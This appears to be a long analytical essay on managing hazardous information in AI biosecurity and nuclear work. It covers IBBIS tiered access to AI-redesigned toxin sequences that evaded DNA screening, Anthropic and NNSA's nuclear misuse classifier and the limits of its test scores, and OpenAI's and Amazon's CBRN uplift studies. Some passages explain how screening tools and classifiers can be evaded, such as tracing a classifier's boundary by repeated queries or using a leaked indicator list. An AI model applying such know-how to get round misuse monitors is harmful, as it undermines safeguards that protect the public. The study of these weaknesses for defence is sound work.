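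*Science* then rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, The Tech reports. The peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had deliberately left out. Journals expect other scientists to be able to repeat a published experiment, but, as Horvitz pointed out, the team was trying to prevent the wrong people from repeating this one.

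The authors proposed to publish the paper but store the hazardous parts with an outside gatekeeper. They approached the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, and worked out the rules with its staff. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper on October 2, 2025. Horvitz believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access, in which more hazardous material has stricter conditions for access.

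### What IBBIS holds and who can see it

Tessa Alexanian, a technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, said on the podcast that the team sorted the restricted material by asking what someone could do with each item and whether publishing it would make harm any easier, given that the AI tools were already public. They ended up with three tiers. One contains the rewritten protein sequences, which would save an attacker the work of setting up the tools. Another adds a record of whether the screening software caught each sequence, which Alexanian thought might make an attacker's life "quite a bit easier". The last contains the code for the whole process.

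The sequences were already hazardous, but recording which ones the screening software caught and which it missed turned them into a guide to evading it. A developer's list of dangerous conversations that its misuse classifier failed to flag would be hazardous for the same reason. Someone who is harmless with access to only the test set could be much more dangerous with access to the scores too.

Researchers who want the restricted material apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement that includes a promise of nondisclosure before they receive anything. The rules allow material to be declassified once a risk has subsided, and they allow another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job. Microsoft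 gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review indefinitely. Horvitz took the idea from a long-running Stanford University study of AI, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university does.

Alexanian wanted most applicants to succeed. The team modeled its checks on those DNA companies already run on their customers, and looked mainly for reasons to refuse people rather than making everyone prove they deserved access. Applicants without a recognized institution can explain why. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses its reasons and invites them to reply. Groves's machine operators could not appeal in this way, and neither can the DNA screeners who get only part of the government's list of dangerous sequences.

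The scheme also let the authors publish more. Alexanian said that a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint went back into the *Science* paper. Because the most sensitive files could be kept under the scheme, the authors no longer had to make every sentence of the paper safe enough for the most cautious reviewer.

These checks are lighter than a government clearance, and a determined insider could probably pass them, as Klaus Fuchs passed his security checks. A signed agreement might deter such a person or help to punish them, but it wouldn't get the files back.

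### Why IBBIS could do what the NSABB could not

The most obvious difference is that IBBIS agreed to take responsibility for choosing the recipients, which no agency would do in 2012. IBBIS had the staff, a procedure and enough money to continue. Horvitz's team also wanted the restrictions, designed them and persuaded the journal to accept them, whereas Fouchier had opposed redaction from the beginning and the NSABB had no power to impose it.

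The hazardous and useful parts of the information were also easier to separate in the Paraphrase Project. For flu surveillance, the hazardous details were the useful part, and the people who needed them worked in health agencies and laboratories worldwide. DNA companies mainly needed a patch, which they had more than a year before the paper came out, and they already belonged to an association that could distribute it. The NSABB couldn't have waited for a patch, because the closest equivalent for a new flu virus is a vaccine.

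A leak of the Paraphrase files would probably have been less dangerous too. They contain computer designs that may not work, made with tools anyone can download, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had real viruses that spread between animals. Even with IBBIS, the NSABB would have had many more applicants for the flu results and a harder decision about who should receive them.

Microsoft hopes that other researchers will copy the scheme, and some have begun to build on it. IBBIS was already discussing a similar process with other groups when the paper came out. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes agreements for sharing data on flaws in DNA screening and plans for a standing group to coordinate the response to new ones. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear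 Threat Initiative, proposes tiered access to the AI tools themselves, and others have suggested tiers for reports on AI evaluations.

Cost may limit how widely this approach is adopted. Microsoft could afford to endow a permanent gatekeeper, but Jamie Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that academics and small startups can't pay for such systems and that governments would have to help.

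### Can outsiders check the results?

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), the same team, gave the patched software a harder test. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The team kept the supplementary data out of the published paper as a potential information hazard and again directed readers to IBBIS.

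They did not report how many people had asked for the earlier data, or how many IBBIS had approved or refused. Microsoft's accounts of the scheme date from its launch, so they don't include these figures either. Without the figures, it's hard to tell whether the process is working as Alexanian hoped. Few refusals could mean that the applicants were all legitimate, that the committee was lax or that hardly anyone had applied. Alexanian told Live Science that the program was "an experiment".

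Access may also be unequal in practice. A biologist at a small institute may find it harder than one at Stanford to show a committee that they are legitimate, even if IBBIS is willing to consider their request. At the National Academies workshop, Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules.

Anyone who wants to challenge the findings has to apply to IBBIS for access. Its technical lead co-wrote both papers, and it offers its own screening tool. The expert committee may be fair, and nobody has reported otherwise, but a skeptic might prefer that people with no connection to the research decide who gets access. A skeptic who found a mistake might also be unable to publish the sequences that proved it, depending on the terms of the agreement.

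The 2026 paper also identifies the tools only by number. Wittmann and colleagues warn that DNA companies face a risk in choosing which tool to buy, because one that catches ordinary threats well may do worse against heavily redesigned ones. But a company cannot tell from the paper which product to avoid.

Most outside criticism since publication has concerned the science. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the work in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) but noted that the team had not made any of the proteins to see if they behaved like the originals. He added that international treaties against biological weapons might forbid such a test. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that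 many of the designs might be impossible to produce in useful amounts, and that producing any of them would take expertise, equipment, time and money.

A reader with permission to see every tier could confirm that the software had missed a given sequence, but the files don't show whether that sequence would have hurt anyone. The best evidence so far on this question comes from a laboratory study that put harmless proteins through a similar redesign. Wittmann and colleagues cite it as a sign that current AI tools may not be able to change a protein enough to get past patched software while keeping it functional. They expect the tools to improve, and the result applies to toxins only to the extent that the harmless proteins resemble them.

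## A nuclear classifier built by engineers without access to the secrets

The companies that screen DNA orders get only part of the government's list of dangerous sequences, but they can fill some of the gaps from published biology. An AI developer that wants to catch people seeking help with a nuclear weapon has less information to work from, because the government classifies much of what the developer would need. The law may even cover what the developer's own staff work out. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate there, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. The same law might apply to a company that wrote its own thorough guide to dangerous nuclear questions.

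Anthropic instead got its guide from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile. The two worked together, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier to detect misuse in conversations about nuclear topics. Anthropic's staff could see users' conversations with its model, Claude, but not the secrets that NNSA's experts knew, and those experts didn't see what users were typing.

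### How they divided the work

NNSA began red teaming Anthropic's models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), it tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse them, for example to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. The setting mattered because a well-informed question can reveal as much as an answer. An expert who asks a public chatbot to confirm an obscure detail shows the company running it that the detail is worth asking about. Inside a government system, cleared testers could presumably ask what they liked and compare the answers with classified facts, without Anthropic seeing the questions or the answers.

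According to Anthropic, after about a year of this, NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team, though not necessarily with the public.

An indicator can be useful to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. A bank can tell its cashiers to call the manager whenever a new customer asks to move a large sum the same day. The cashiers don't need to know which fraud the bank has in mind, and people who hear the rule from them won't learn how to commit that fraud.

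Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could flag concerning questions in real time. To test it, they took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. They ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on NNSA's comments and repeated the process.

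The synthetic prompts let NNSA keep some information classified and let Anthropic protect its users' data. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that privacy was the reason for not using real conversations (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Unlike most workers on the Manhattan Project, Anthropic's staff knew what they were building. But nobody who knew the classified facts could read real users' conversations, which limits what either side can say about how well the classifier works.

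### What a 96% score means

Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries and flagged no benign prompts as harmful. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* initially reported that the classifier had mislabeled benign conversations as harmful. Axios later corrected the story to report that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

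Anthropic didn't publish how many of the prompts were harmful, but the percentages allow an estimate. The classifier had no false positives, so every error was a harmful prompt it missed. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all the prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). FedScoop puts the total at more than 300. If it was 300, about 220 prompts were harmful and 80 were benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones. These counts, and the calculations that follow from them, are rough estimates that neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published.

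The classifier flagged none of the 80 benign prompts, but it could still have a false positive rate of a few percent. If it wrongly flags a fraction *p* of benign conversations, its chance of getting all 80 right is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%, so the test makes a higher rate unlikely. The statistical "rule of three" gives nearly the same limit: after *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would still have had a 45% chance of a perfect score.

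Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but eighty prompts are too few to establish that. The exact false positive rate matters in real traffic, where the proportion of harmful conversations is presumably tiny. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. At a false positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag almost 3,700 harmless ones, or nearly 40 for each harmful one it caught. At 0.1%, it would flag about 100 harmless ones, which a small team could read in a few days.

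To show that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without an error. Benign prompts are the easiest part of such a test to collect, since they can come from physics coursework and news stories and reveal no secrets. NNSA would have had to check more labels, but most of them would have been obvious.

The 94.8% detection rate is also imprecise. It comes from about 220 harmful prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 91% and 97%. That range assumes the test prompts were a fair sample of harmful questions, and there are two reasons to doubt this.

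Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of testing. If the final score includes prompts that the team had already used to correct the classifier, it will overstate the classifier's performance. Anthropic doesn't say whether it reserved new prompts for the final test, and Axios describes the synthetic prompts as material for both training and testing.

The more serious reason is that people who didn't know the secrets generated the harmful prompts, using NNSA's examples as a guide. If neither the list nor the examples hint at some kind of dangerous question, Anthropic's engineers couldn't have built the classifier to catch it or included it in the test. The 94.8% is therefore good evidence that the classifier can apply what NNSA shared, but much weaker evidence that what NNSA shared covers the danger.

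### News stories and the limits of a single conversation

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experiment on a percentage of Claude's traffic and found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones, which had been clear examples of harmful or benign exchanges. The classifier flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons back into the news.

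Another Anthropic tool, hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together, and it correctly identified these as harmless discussion of current events. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly what the added context showed, but a batch of questions about the same country in the same week probably comes from people following the news.

Access to more secrets wouldn't have helped with this mistake, because the missing fact was about that week's news. Even a weapons physicist with the highest clearance might have hesitated over one of these conversations if shown it alone. An annotator who is unsure about a single message may ask to see more hazardous material when they actually need the rest of the conversation, or a few similar ones. A summary can provide that context without much additional exposure, since an annotator can tell that a conversation is about the news from its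 subject and tone, with hardly any technical detail.

This context only becomes available once similar conversations have been gathered. A classifier that blocks answers in real time has to decide before then, so a reader with an innocent question about the news would get no answer. If the classifier only flags conversations for later review, the summary can show that they are harmless before anybody acts. Anthropic describes the nuclear classifier as monitoring traffic, which leaves time for this.

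The summaries, as Anthropic describes them, cover conversations that the classifier has already flagged. They can be used to remove false alarms, but not to find harmful conversations that the classifier missed. If each of someone's questions looked ordinary to the classifier, the conversation would never reach a reviewer who could consider them together.

That gap may be especially wide in the nuclear field. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of advanced AI, reports that specialist knowledge that is harmful by itself is harder to identify there than in biology or chemistry. Many of the risks its experts discussed involve the security of nuclear sites and closely resemble the risks to other critical infrastructure. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, found that the experts worried most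 about a model's ability to draw conclusions from huge amounts of public information. A classifier built to recognize weapons development might not flag a question about any single public document.

Anthropic has one piece of evidence that the classifier catches harmful content in use. Some of the company's red teamers, who didn't know it was running, gave Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This was a fair blind test of whether it works on live traffic. It provides little evidence about evasion, because people who don't know a classifier is there won't try to get past it. The red teamers were also Anthropic staff, so their idea of a concerning nuclear question was probably similar to that of the colleagues who wrote the test prompts.

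### Fixing a mistake without knowing the reason

When NNSA tells Anthropic that the classifier missed a harmful prompt, how much the engineers can do depends on the prompt. If it plainly matches one of the indicators, the classifier failed to apply that indicator. The engineers can add similar examples or lower the score at which the classifier flags a conversation, without knowing why the indicator is on the list.

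If the prompt matches no indicator, the engineers have its label but no rule that explains it. They can train the classifier on the prompt and variations of it, but they don't know which part worried NNSA, so their variations may keep the wrong part. Feynman made a similar complaint about Oak Ridge, that people who know a rule but not the reason for it can't tell which new cases it covers.

NNSA can help by writing a broader indicator that covers the missed prompt without explaining it, but this produces more false alarms. The bakery with the secret recipe could tell its annotators to flag every mention of the cellar, but it would then have to read harmless messages too, such as one about the cellar's broken light bulb.

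The engineers could also change the prompt one detail at a time and ask NNSA to label each version. Programmers normally track down faults this way, and it would probably find the boundary between harmful and benign quite quickly, but it would also show the engineers roughly what NNSA was hiding. A few dozen labels on nearly identical prompts could give away a lot, even though a few hundred spread over many subjects probably give away very little. NNSA therefore has most reason to refuse the checks that would be most useful for correcting the classifier. Anyone who could query the finished classifier without limit could trace the same boundary, so Anthropic has to protect the classifier as well as the list.

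Anthropic says that the hardest part of the project was bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, and that NNSA's feedback made the classifier more precise. It doesn't give the scores from successive rounds, so outsiders can't see how quickly the errors fell or which kinds were hardest to remove. All the errors left at the end were misses. This could be because engineers can correct false alarms with ordinary knowledge but need secrets to understand some of the misses, or because the threshold for flagging was high.

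### Who can check the list?

Anthropic can test whether the classifier follows the list, but not whether the list is complete. The most sensitive indicators are the most likely to be missing, since NNSA would have had to leave out anything it couldn't express at a level Anthropic was allowed to see. NNSA can compare the list with the secrets, but that check isn't independent, because NNSA wrote the list and the Energy Department's national laboratories helped develop the classifier. An academic without a clearance can't do either check.

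An independent audit would need people with clearances who had taken no part in the project. They could write new prompts using everything they knew, run them through a copy of the classifier in a secure environment, and tell Anthropic only what percentage it caught. SecureBio does something like this in biology when it gives developers overall statistics but withholds the solutions. A low score would show that the list had gaps without revealing where they were, although the engineers would again have to fix mistakes they couldn't see. Anthropic reports no test of this kind.

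Even that audit wouldn't cover what real users type. Anthropic says that the classifier performs well on real traffic, but its staff can judge this best for the conversations the classifier flags. To find out how many harmful conversations it misses, someone would have to read a sample of those it passes, and Anthropic's reviewers might not recognize a dangerous one. If they suspected that a conversation was dangerous, they could rewrite it as a synthetic prompt, with the personal details removed, and send that to NNSA, but they would still miss the ones that didn't raise their suspicion.

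### Doubts about the approach

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) are skeptical of AI companies' safeguards in general. Their paper, *Fission for Algorithms*, is about using AI to write licensing documents for nuclear plants, but two of their objections apply more widely. They argue that attackers can bypass any guardrail, because researchers have repeatedly found attacks that work across different models. They also object to AI companies holding sensitive nuclear data, because a company could leak it and because having it would give the company too much power.

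The division of work between Anthropic and NNSA largely meets the second objection. NNSA kept its secrets, so someone who stole everything Anthropic had received would get a list of warning signs and some example prompts. Those would help a person avoid detection, but they are far from a weapon design. The division doesn't address the first objection. The work on attacks that Guerra and Khlaaf cite dates from 2022 to 2024 and doesn't prove that every future safeguard must fail. Still, Anthropic has published no test in which people who knew about the nuclear classifier tried to get past it.

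Nuclear security experts also question whether knowledge is the right thing to guard. According to Lackner and Kara, the main obstacle for a terrorist group is getting hold of nuclear material, which governments and operators keep behind armed guards and fortified barriers. They argue that developers can make significant progress without discussing the technical details of weapons, by asking whether a model could help someone defeat that security. This would spare developers most of the trouble with classified weapons information. But the Frontier Model Forum found that much of the critical information about site security is also sensitive or classified, and that without it developers struggle to work out how harm could happen, design tests or decide how much risk is too much.

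If getting nuclear material is the main obstacle to building a weapon, a classifier for weapons questions protects only a secondary one. It may still be worth having, because it costs little compared with guarding a plant and the harm it might prevent is so large. But its detection rate doesn't measure the share of nuclear plots it would stop.

### Sharing the classifier, and the 2026 dispute

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it, which a spokesperson told FedScoop would be easy. The software may well be easy to reproduce, but the list is harder to share because each new company adds people who could leak it. Each new classifier would also need its own rounds of checking by NNSA.

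The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a group that aims to build a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and safeguards. But the Forum's January 2026 research update links to the classifier only in passing, in a sentence about possible safeguards such as "implementing classifiers to flag keywords", and names no other company that has adopted it. The Forum still wanted tests that use no sensitive or classified information, and it thought nuclear experts could describe credible threats to developers without revealing sensitive details, as NNSA tried to do with its list.

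A month later, the partnership was in doubt. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that agencies had six months to phase the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, but the statement didn't mention the classifier.

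The order didn't require Anthropic to switch the classifier off, and the company can run it without the government's help. But Anthropic would need NNSA to keep it up to date. New models may give kinds of help that the testers of Claude 3 Sonnet never saw, and NNSA would have to test those models to know which indicators to add. Without NNSA, Anthropic's engineers could still measure how well the classifier applies the old list, but the score might stay at 96% long after the list had become inadequate.

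## Two human studies of weapons planning: splitting the task or grading the whole plan

Anthropic and NNSA could keep users' conversations separate from nuclear secrets because a classifier only has to recognize a dangerous question. An uplift study is harder to divide. It measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than with other resources, such as a search engine, so some people have to attempt the task and others have to read and judge the attempts.

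In a 2024 study, OpenAI gave participants pieces of the task that didn't fit together. Amazon asked for complete attack plans in a study published in 2026. Amazon could therefore learn more about whether the plans would work, but it also showed more complete material to many more people.

### Five tasks that don't join up

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 got a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students got the ordinary version.

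Biosecurity specialists at an outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and every participant did all five. Each task concerned a different agent and a different process, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for any one weapon.

This is safer than splitting one document among several annotators, who could reassemble it by talking to each other. OpenAI's participants could not have put together a full plan that way, because they all saw the same five tasks and the study left out the steps connecting them. Some of what they learned might still carry over, since researching a stage for one agent probably gives a person a better idea of how to research it for another.

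OpenAI also screened its participants. All were US citizens or permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a nondisclosure agreement. In training, they were warned that what they wrote could help an attacker even if every fact came from a public source, and were told not to save, post or discuss any of it. The models ran on firewalled servers that participants could reach only during the experiment.

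Unlike the students, the biologists had to work in a secure facility, where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. The biologists were on paper the more established group, but OpenAI based its physical security on the model being used rather than the person using it, and some of the biologists were using a model that would answer anything.

For each task, Gryphon Scientific wrote a detailed rubric based on what an ideal answer would contain. An outside expert scored the answers against it, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI autograder checked them again. The experts didn't know which participants had used GPT-4. This let two people grade the work of a hundred. But the rubric, which OpenAI did not publish, was close to an answer key and probably more dangerous than most of the answers.

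### What the precautions cost

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were similar, at 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although a single test of total accuracy would have been significant without that correction. The company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

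OpenAI had kept the sample small partly to limit exposure. It wanted to repeat the study for later models, and each repetition would create a new group of people who knew more about biological threats. It also expected other developers to run their own studies.

The cost was statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A standard formula gives the smallest difference that a comparison of two equal groups is likely to detect, measured in standard deviations:

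(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, 1.645 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. OpenAI had 25 people in each group, so the formula gives about 0.7. An effect that large would put the average participant using the model above three-quarters of the people working without it. The correction for multiple comparisons made smaller effects even harder to detect.

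The smallest effect a study can detect shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants (*n*), so a developer that wants to detect an effect half as large must expose four times as many people to the material.

OpenAI pointed out that most statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, but in a study like this a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. A small sample makes missing a danger more likely. So a developer that cuts its sample to reduce the risk of a leak accepts a higher risk of releasing a model that is more dangerous than it looked.

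For security reasons, the study also limited participants to five supervised hours and gave GPT-4 no tools such as web browsing. The time limit seems to have caused few problems, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the typical participant took about three hours. But an attacker with several weeks could go back and correct mistakes, which participants had little chance to do. Security also accounted for a good part of the study's expense.

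OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, and that a quick search often turned up detailed instructions. This weakens the case for these precautions. If the information is that easy to find, the participants learned little that they couldn't have looked up at home. But the tasks did tell them what to look up, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

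A developer can also replace the dangerous material with something safer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices carried out harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for a more dangerous procedure. Half of them could use AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, about thirty times as long as OpenAI allowed. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results and approved publication.

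This study also had too little power, for a different reason. The researchers had expected about 40% of the people with AI models and 19% of the others to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. They estimated that, with so few successes, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also kept the tasks separate, so the study couldn't show whether a participant could have carried out the whole procedure.

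Both samples were large for the field. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

### Amazon's complete plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger study of a model that Amazon had not yet released. The 527 participants, all non-experts, wrote complete attack plans, each in one of the four CBRN domains. A scenario fixed the weapon, the target and the budget, and the participants planned the remaining stages.

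Some participants had only a search engine, and others had the model from the beginning. The rest wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Amazon could therefore measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

Amazon invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. In the chemical, biological and radiological domains, it accepted only people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on the model's advice and that people with a lot of training didn't need it. This makes sense for measuring uplift, but the study therefore gave hazardous material to the people whom that material could help most. When Jacob Beal's group decided whom to tell about the flaw in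 DNA screening, it chose people who could almost have found it themselves. An uplift study can choose its graders this way, but not its participants.

Amazon's graders were 67 experts. Some had technical knowledge of the weapons, and others, the operational experts, knew about terrorism, organized crime, or police and intelligence work. Two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. When the two technical or the two operational ratings were far apart, another expert rated the plan, so each plan received four to six ratings.

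Judging by the group sizes, the experts read about 700 plans in all, counting the revised ones. (The groups add up to 531 people rather than 527, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) If the experts shared the work evenly, each chemical or biological specialist read about 30 plans, and each operational expert about 44. Mostly the same people graded the radiological and nuclear plans, so they would have read about 60 each.

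### Why fragments can't show whether a plan works

A plan for moving a piano may have a good section on hiring a van and another on getting the piano out of the house, but the plan fails if the van is too small for the piano. A grader who reads only one section will give that section a high score, because only someone who reads both can see the mistake.

Probability theory has a rule for combining the stages. If a plan has *k* stages and *S*₁ means that the first one succeeds, then:

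P(plan succeeds) = P(*S*₁) × P(*S*₂ | *S*₁) × … × P(*S*ₖ | *S*₁, …, *S*ₖ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each stage's probability must assume that the earlier stages have worked. With five stages at 60% each, the whole plan then has about an 8% chance. Without that assumption, the chance for the whole plan could be anything from zero to 60%, even if every stage is rated at 60%.

OpenAI's scores can't be combined in this way because each stage concerned a different agent, so the scores don't describe a single plan. Amazon asked its graders to rate each stage as if all the previous ones had succeeded, which the formula requires. The graders then estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver a weapon and, outside the nuclear domain, the chance that it would cause mass casualties.

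In principle, Amazon could have given each stage to a different expert and multiplied the results, so that hardly anyone read a complete plan. Each expert would have needed to know what the earlier stages were supposed to produce. A one-line summary might be enough for some stages, but others would probably require so much detail that splitting the plan would do little to limit exposure. Gupta and colleagues don't report trying this.

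The chemical result would have looked much more alarming if the study had rated only the quality of the model's instruction. Experts judged that 69% of the chemical plans written or revised with the model reflected instruction as good as an expert teacher's. But in the overall ratings, the technical experts put the average chance that such a plan would deliver a weapon at only 11%.

Ratings of whole plans can also be compared with real events. Gupta and colleagues took their thresholds from databases of past plots and smuggling cases. Of 42 known radiological plots, 3 (about 7%) got as far as using a weapon, while experts' ratings of the model-assisted plans averaged 23%. The comparison is loose because an expert's guess about a plan on paper may be too generous, and nobody can check it by carrying out the plan.

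Amazon counted an uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. According to Gupta and colleagues, only the radiological domain met this standard, though the improvement they describe there was mainly in new plans. Amazon then added training data and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon retested it, but they don't say how many people took part in the second test.

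The study also had less statistical power than its size suggests, because Amazon spread the participants over four domains. For new plans, each comparison had roughly 45 people with the model and 90 without it. By the formula used above, adjusted for unequal groups, each comparison could detect a difference as small as about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for OpenAI. Amazon needed more than five times as many participants to achieve this, although it also covered three domains that OpenAI left out.

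### What Amazon reports about security

Gupta and colleagues describe far fewer precautions than OpenAI did. Amazon asked registrants about their citizenship and military and other affiliations, and staff checked by hand that each person met the entry requirements. The model appeared under a false name so that participants couldn't tell who had made it, a measure that did more to protect Amazon's secrets than to protect the public. Each facilitator looked after 5 to 15 participants.

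The paper mentions no background checks, nondisclosure agreements, monitored rooms or ethics board. Amazon may have used any of these without reporting them. Another developer that wanted to copy the study would have to work out its own security, and outsiders can't tell whether the 527 participants were obliged to keep their plans confidential.

Facilitators read the plans before the experts did. At the end of each session, they checked that every plan was complete and removed remarks that would have shown the graders who had used the model. A second quality check followed. Participants also appear to have received a sample plan beforehand, showing how much detail to include. They wrote in the first person as an attacker whose life story and motives Amazon had supplied, and some may have found this distressing.

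### Scores without explanations

Amazon told its technical experts to give their best estimates and not to fill in missing details. If a plan left out a step or got one wrong, the experts were supposed to lower the score without identifying the step or explaining the error.

An expert who writes down why a plan fails has done part of the attacker's work, and several hundred plans with such notes would be far more dangerous than the plans alone. A score of 3 out of 10 doesn't help anyone repair a plan. The method also needed no answer key like OpenAI's rubric, because the experts relied on what they already knew. But that is presumably why Amazon needed 67 experts when OpenAI needed two.

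Scores alone make disagreements hard to settle. Suppose one technical expert gives a plan a 60% chance of success and another gives it 5%, because she knows that one of its steps can't work. Because their scores are so far apart, a third expert reviews the plan, also misses the problem, and gives it 60%. The average is about 42%, though the plan is nearly hopeless. If the second expert had been allowed to write one sentence explaining the problem, the other two would probably have changed their minds.

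The developer also has a harder time learning from the results. Because the experts scored each stage separately, Amazon could see roughly where in a plan the model had helped, but not how. Gupta and colleagues list five follow-up steps, all meant to find out why the model had a particular effect.

The answer may be in the 6,829 conversations that participants had with the model. Someone apparently worked out at least part of it, because Amazon's new training data targeted the kinds of help Amazon had identified. If staff did this by reading the conversations, the rule spared the experts from writing anything dangerous but increased the amount of dangerous text that others had to read.

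### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that each person in a study has the same small chance *p* of leaking something, and that they act independently. The chance that one person doesn't leak is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* people does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the result is about 10% for OpenAI's 100 participants. For Amazon's 527 participants and 67 graders, 594 people in all, it is about 45%. The value of *p* is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

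| Chance that each person leaks | 67 people | 100 people | 594 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 10% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 63% | 99.7% |

For Amazon's study to be as safe as OpenAI's by this measure, each person in it would have to be about one-sixth as likely to leak. Repeating a study with new people has the same effect as enlarging it. If ten developers each ran a study with 100 new people, and *p* were one in a thousand, the chance that at least one person would leak would be 63%. A developer could use the same people again, but they would learn more each time and would soon stop being novices.

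The count of 594 includes people who never used the model. About 350 participants used it, and the rest had only a search engine, so they could leak mostly information they could have found at home. Counting only the 350 participants and the 67 graders lowers the figure to about 34%. Including facilitators and other staff would raise it again.

The formula also treats every leak as equally bad. An OpenAI participant could leak five answers about five different agents, while an Amazon participant could leak a complete plan, though usually an amateur's one that experts thought would fail. A grader had read dozens of plans and could tell which were the best.

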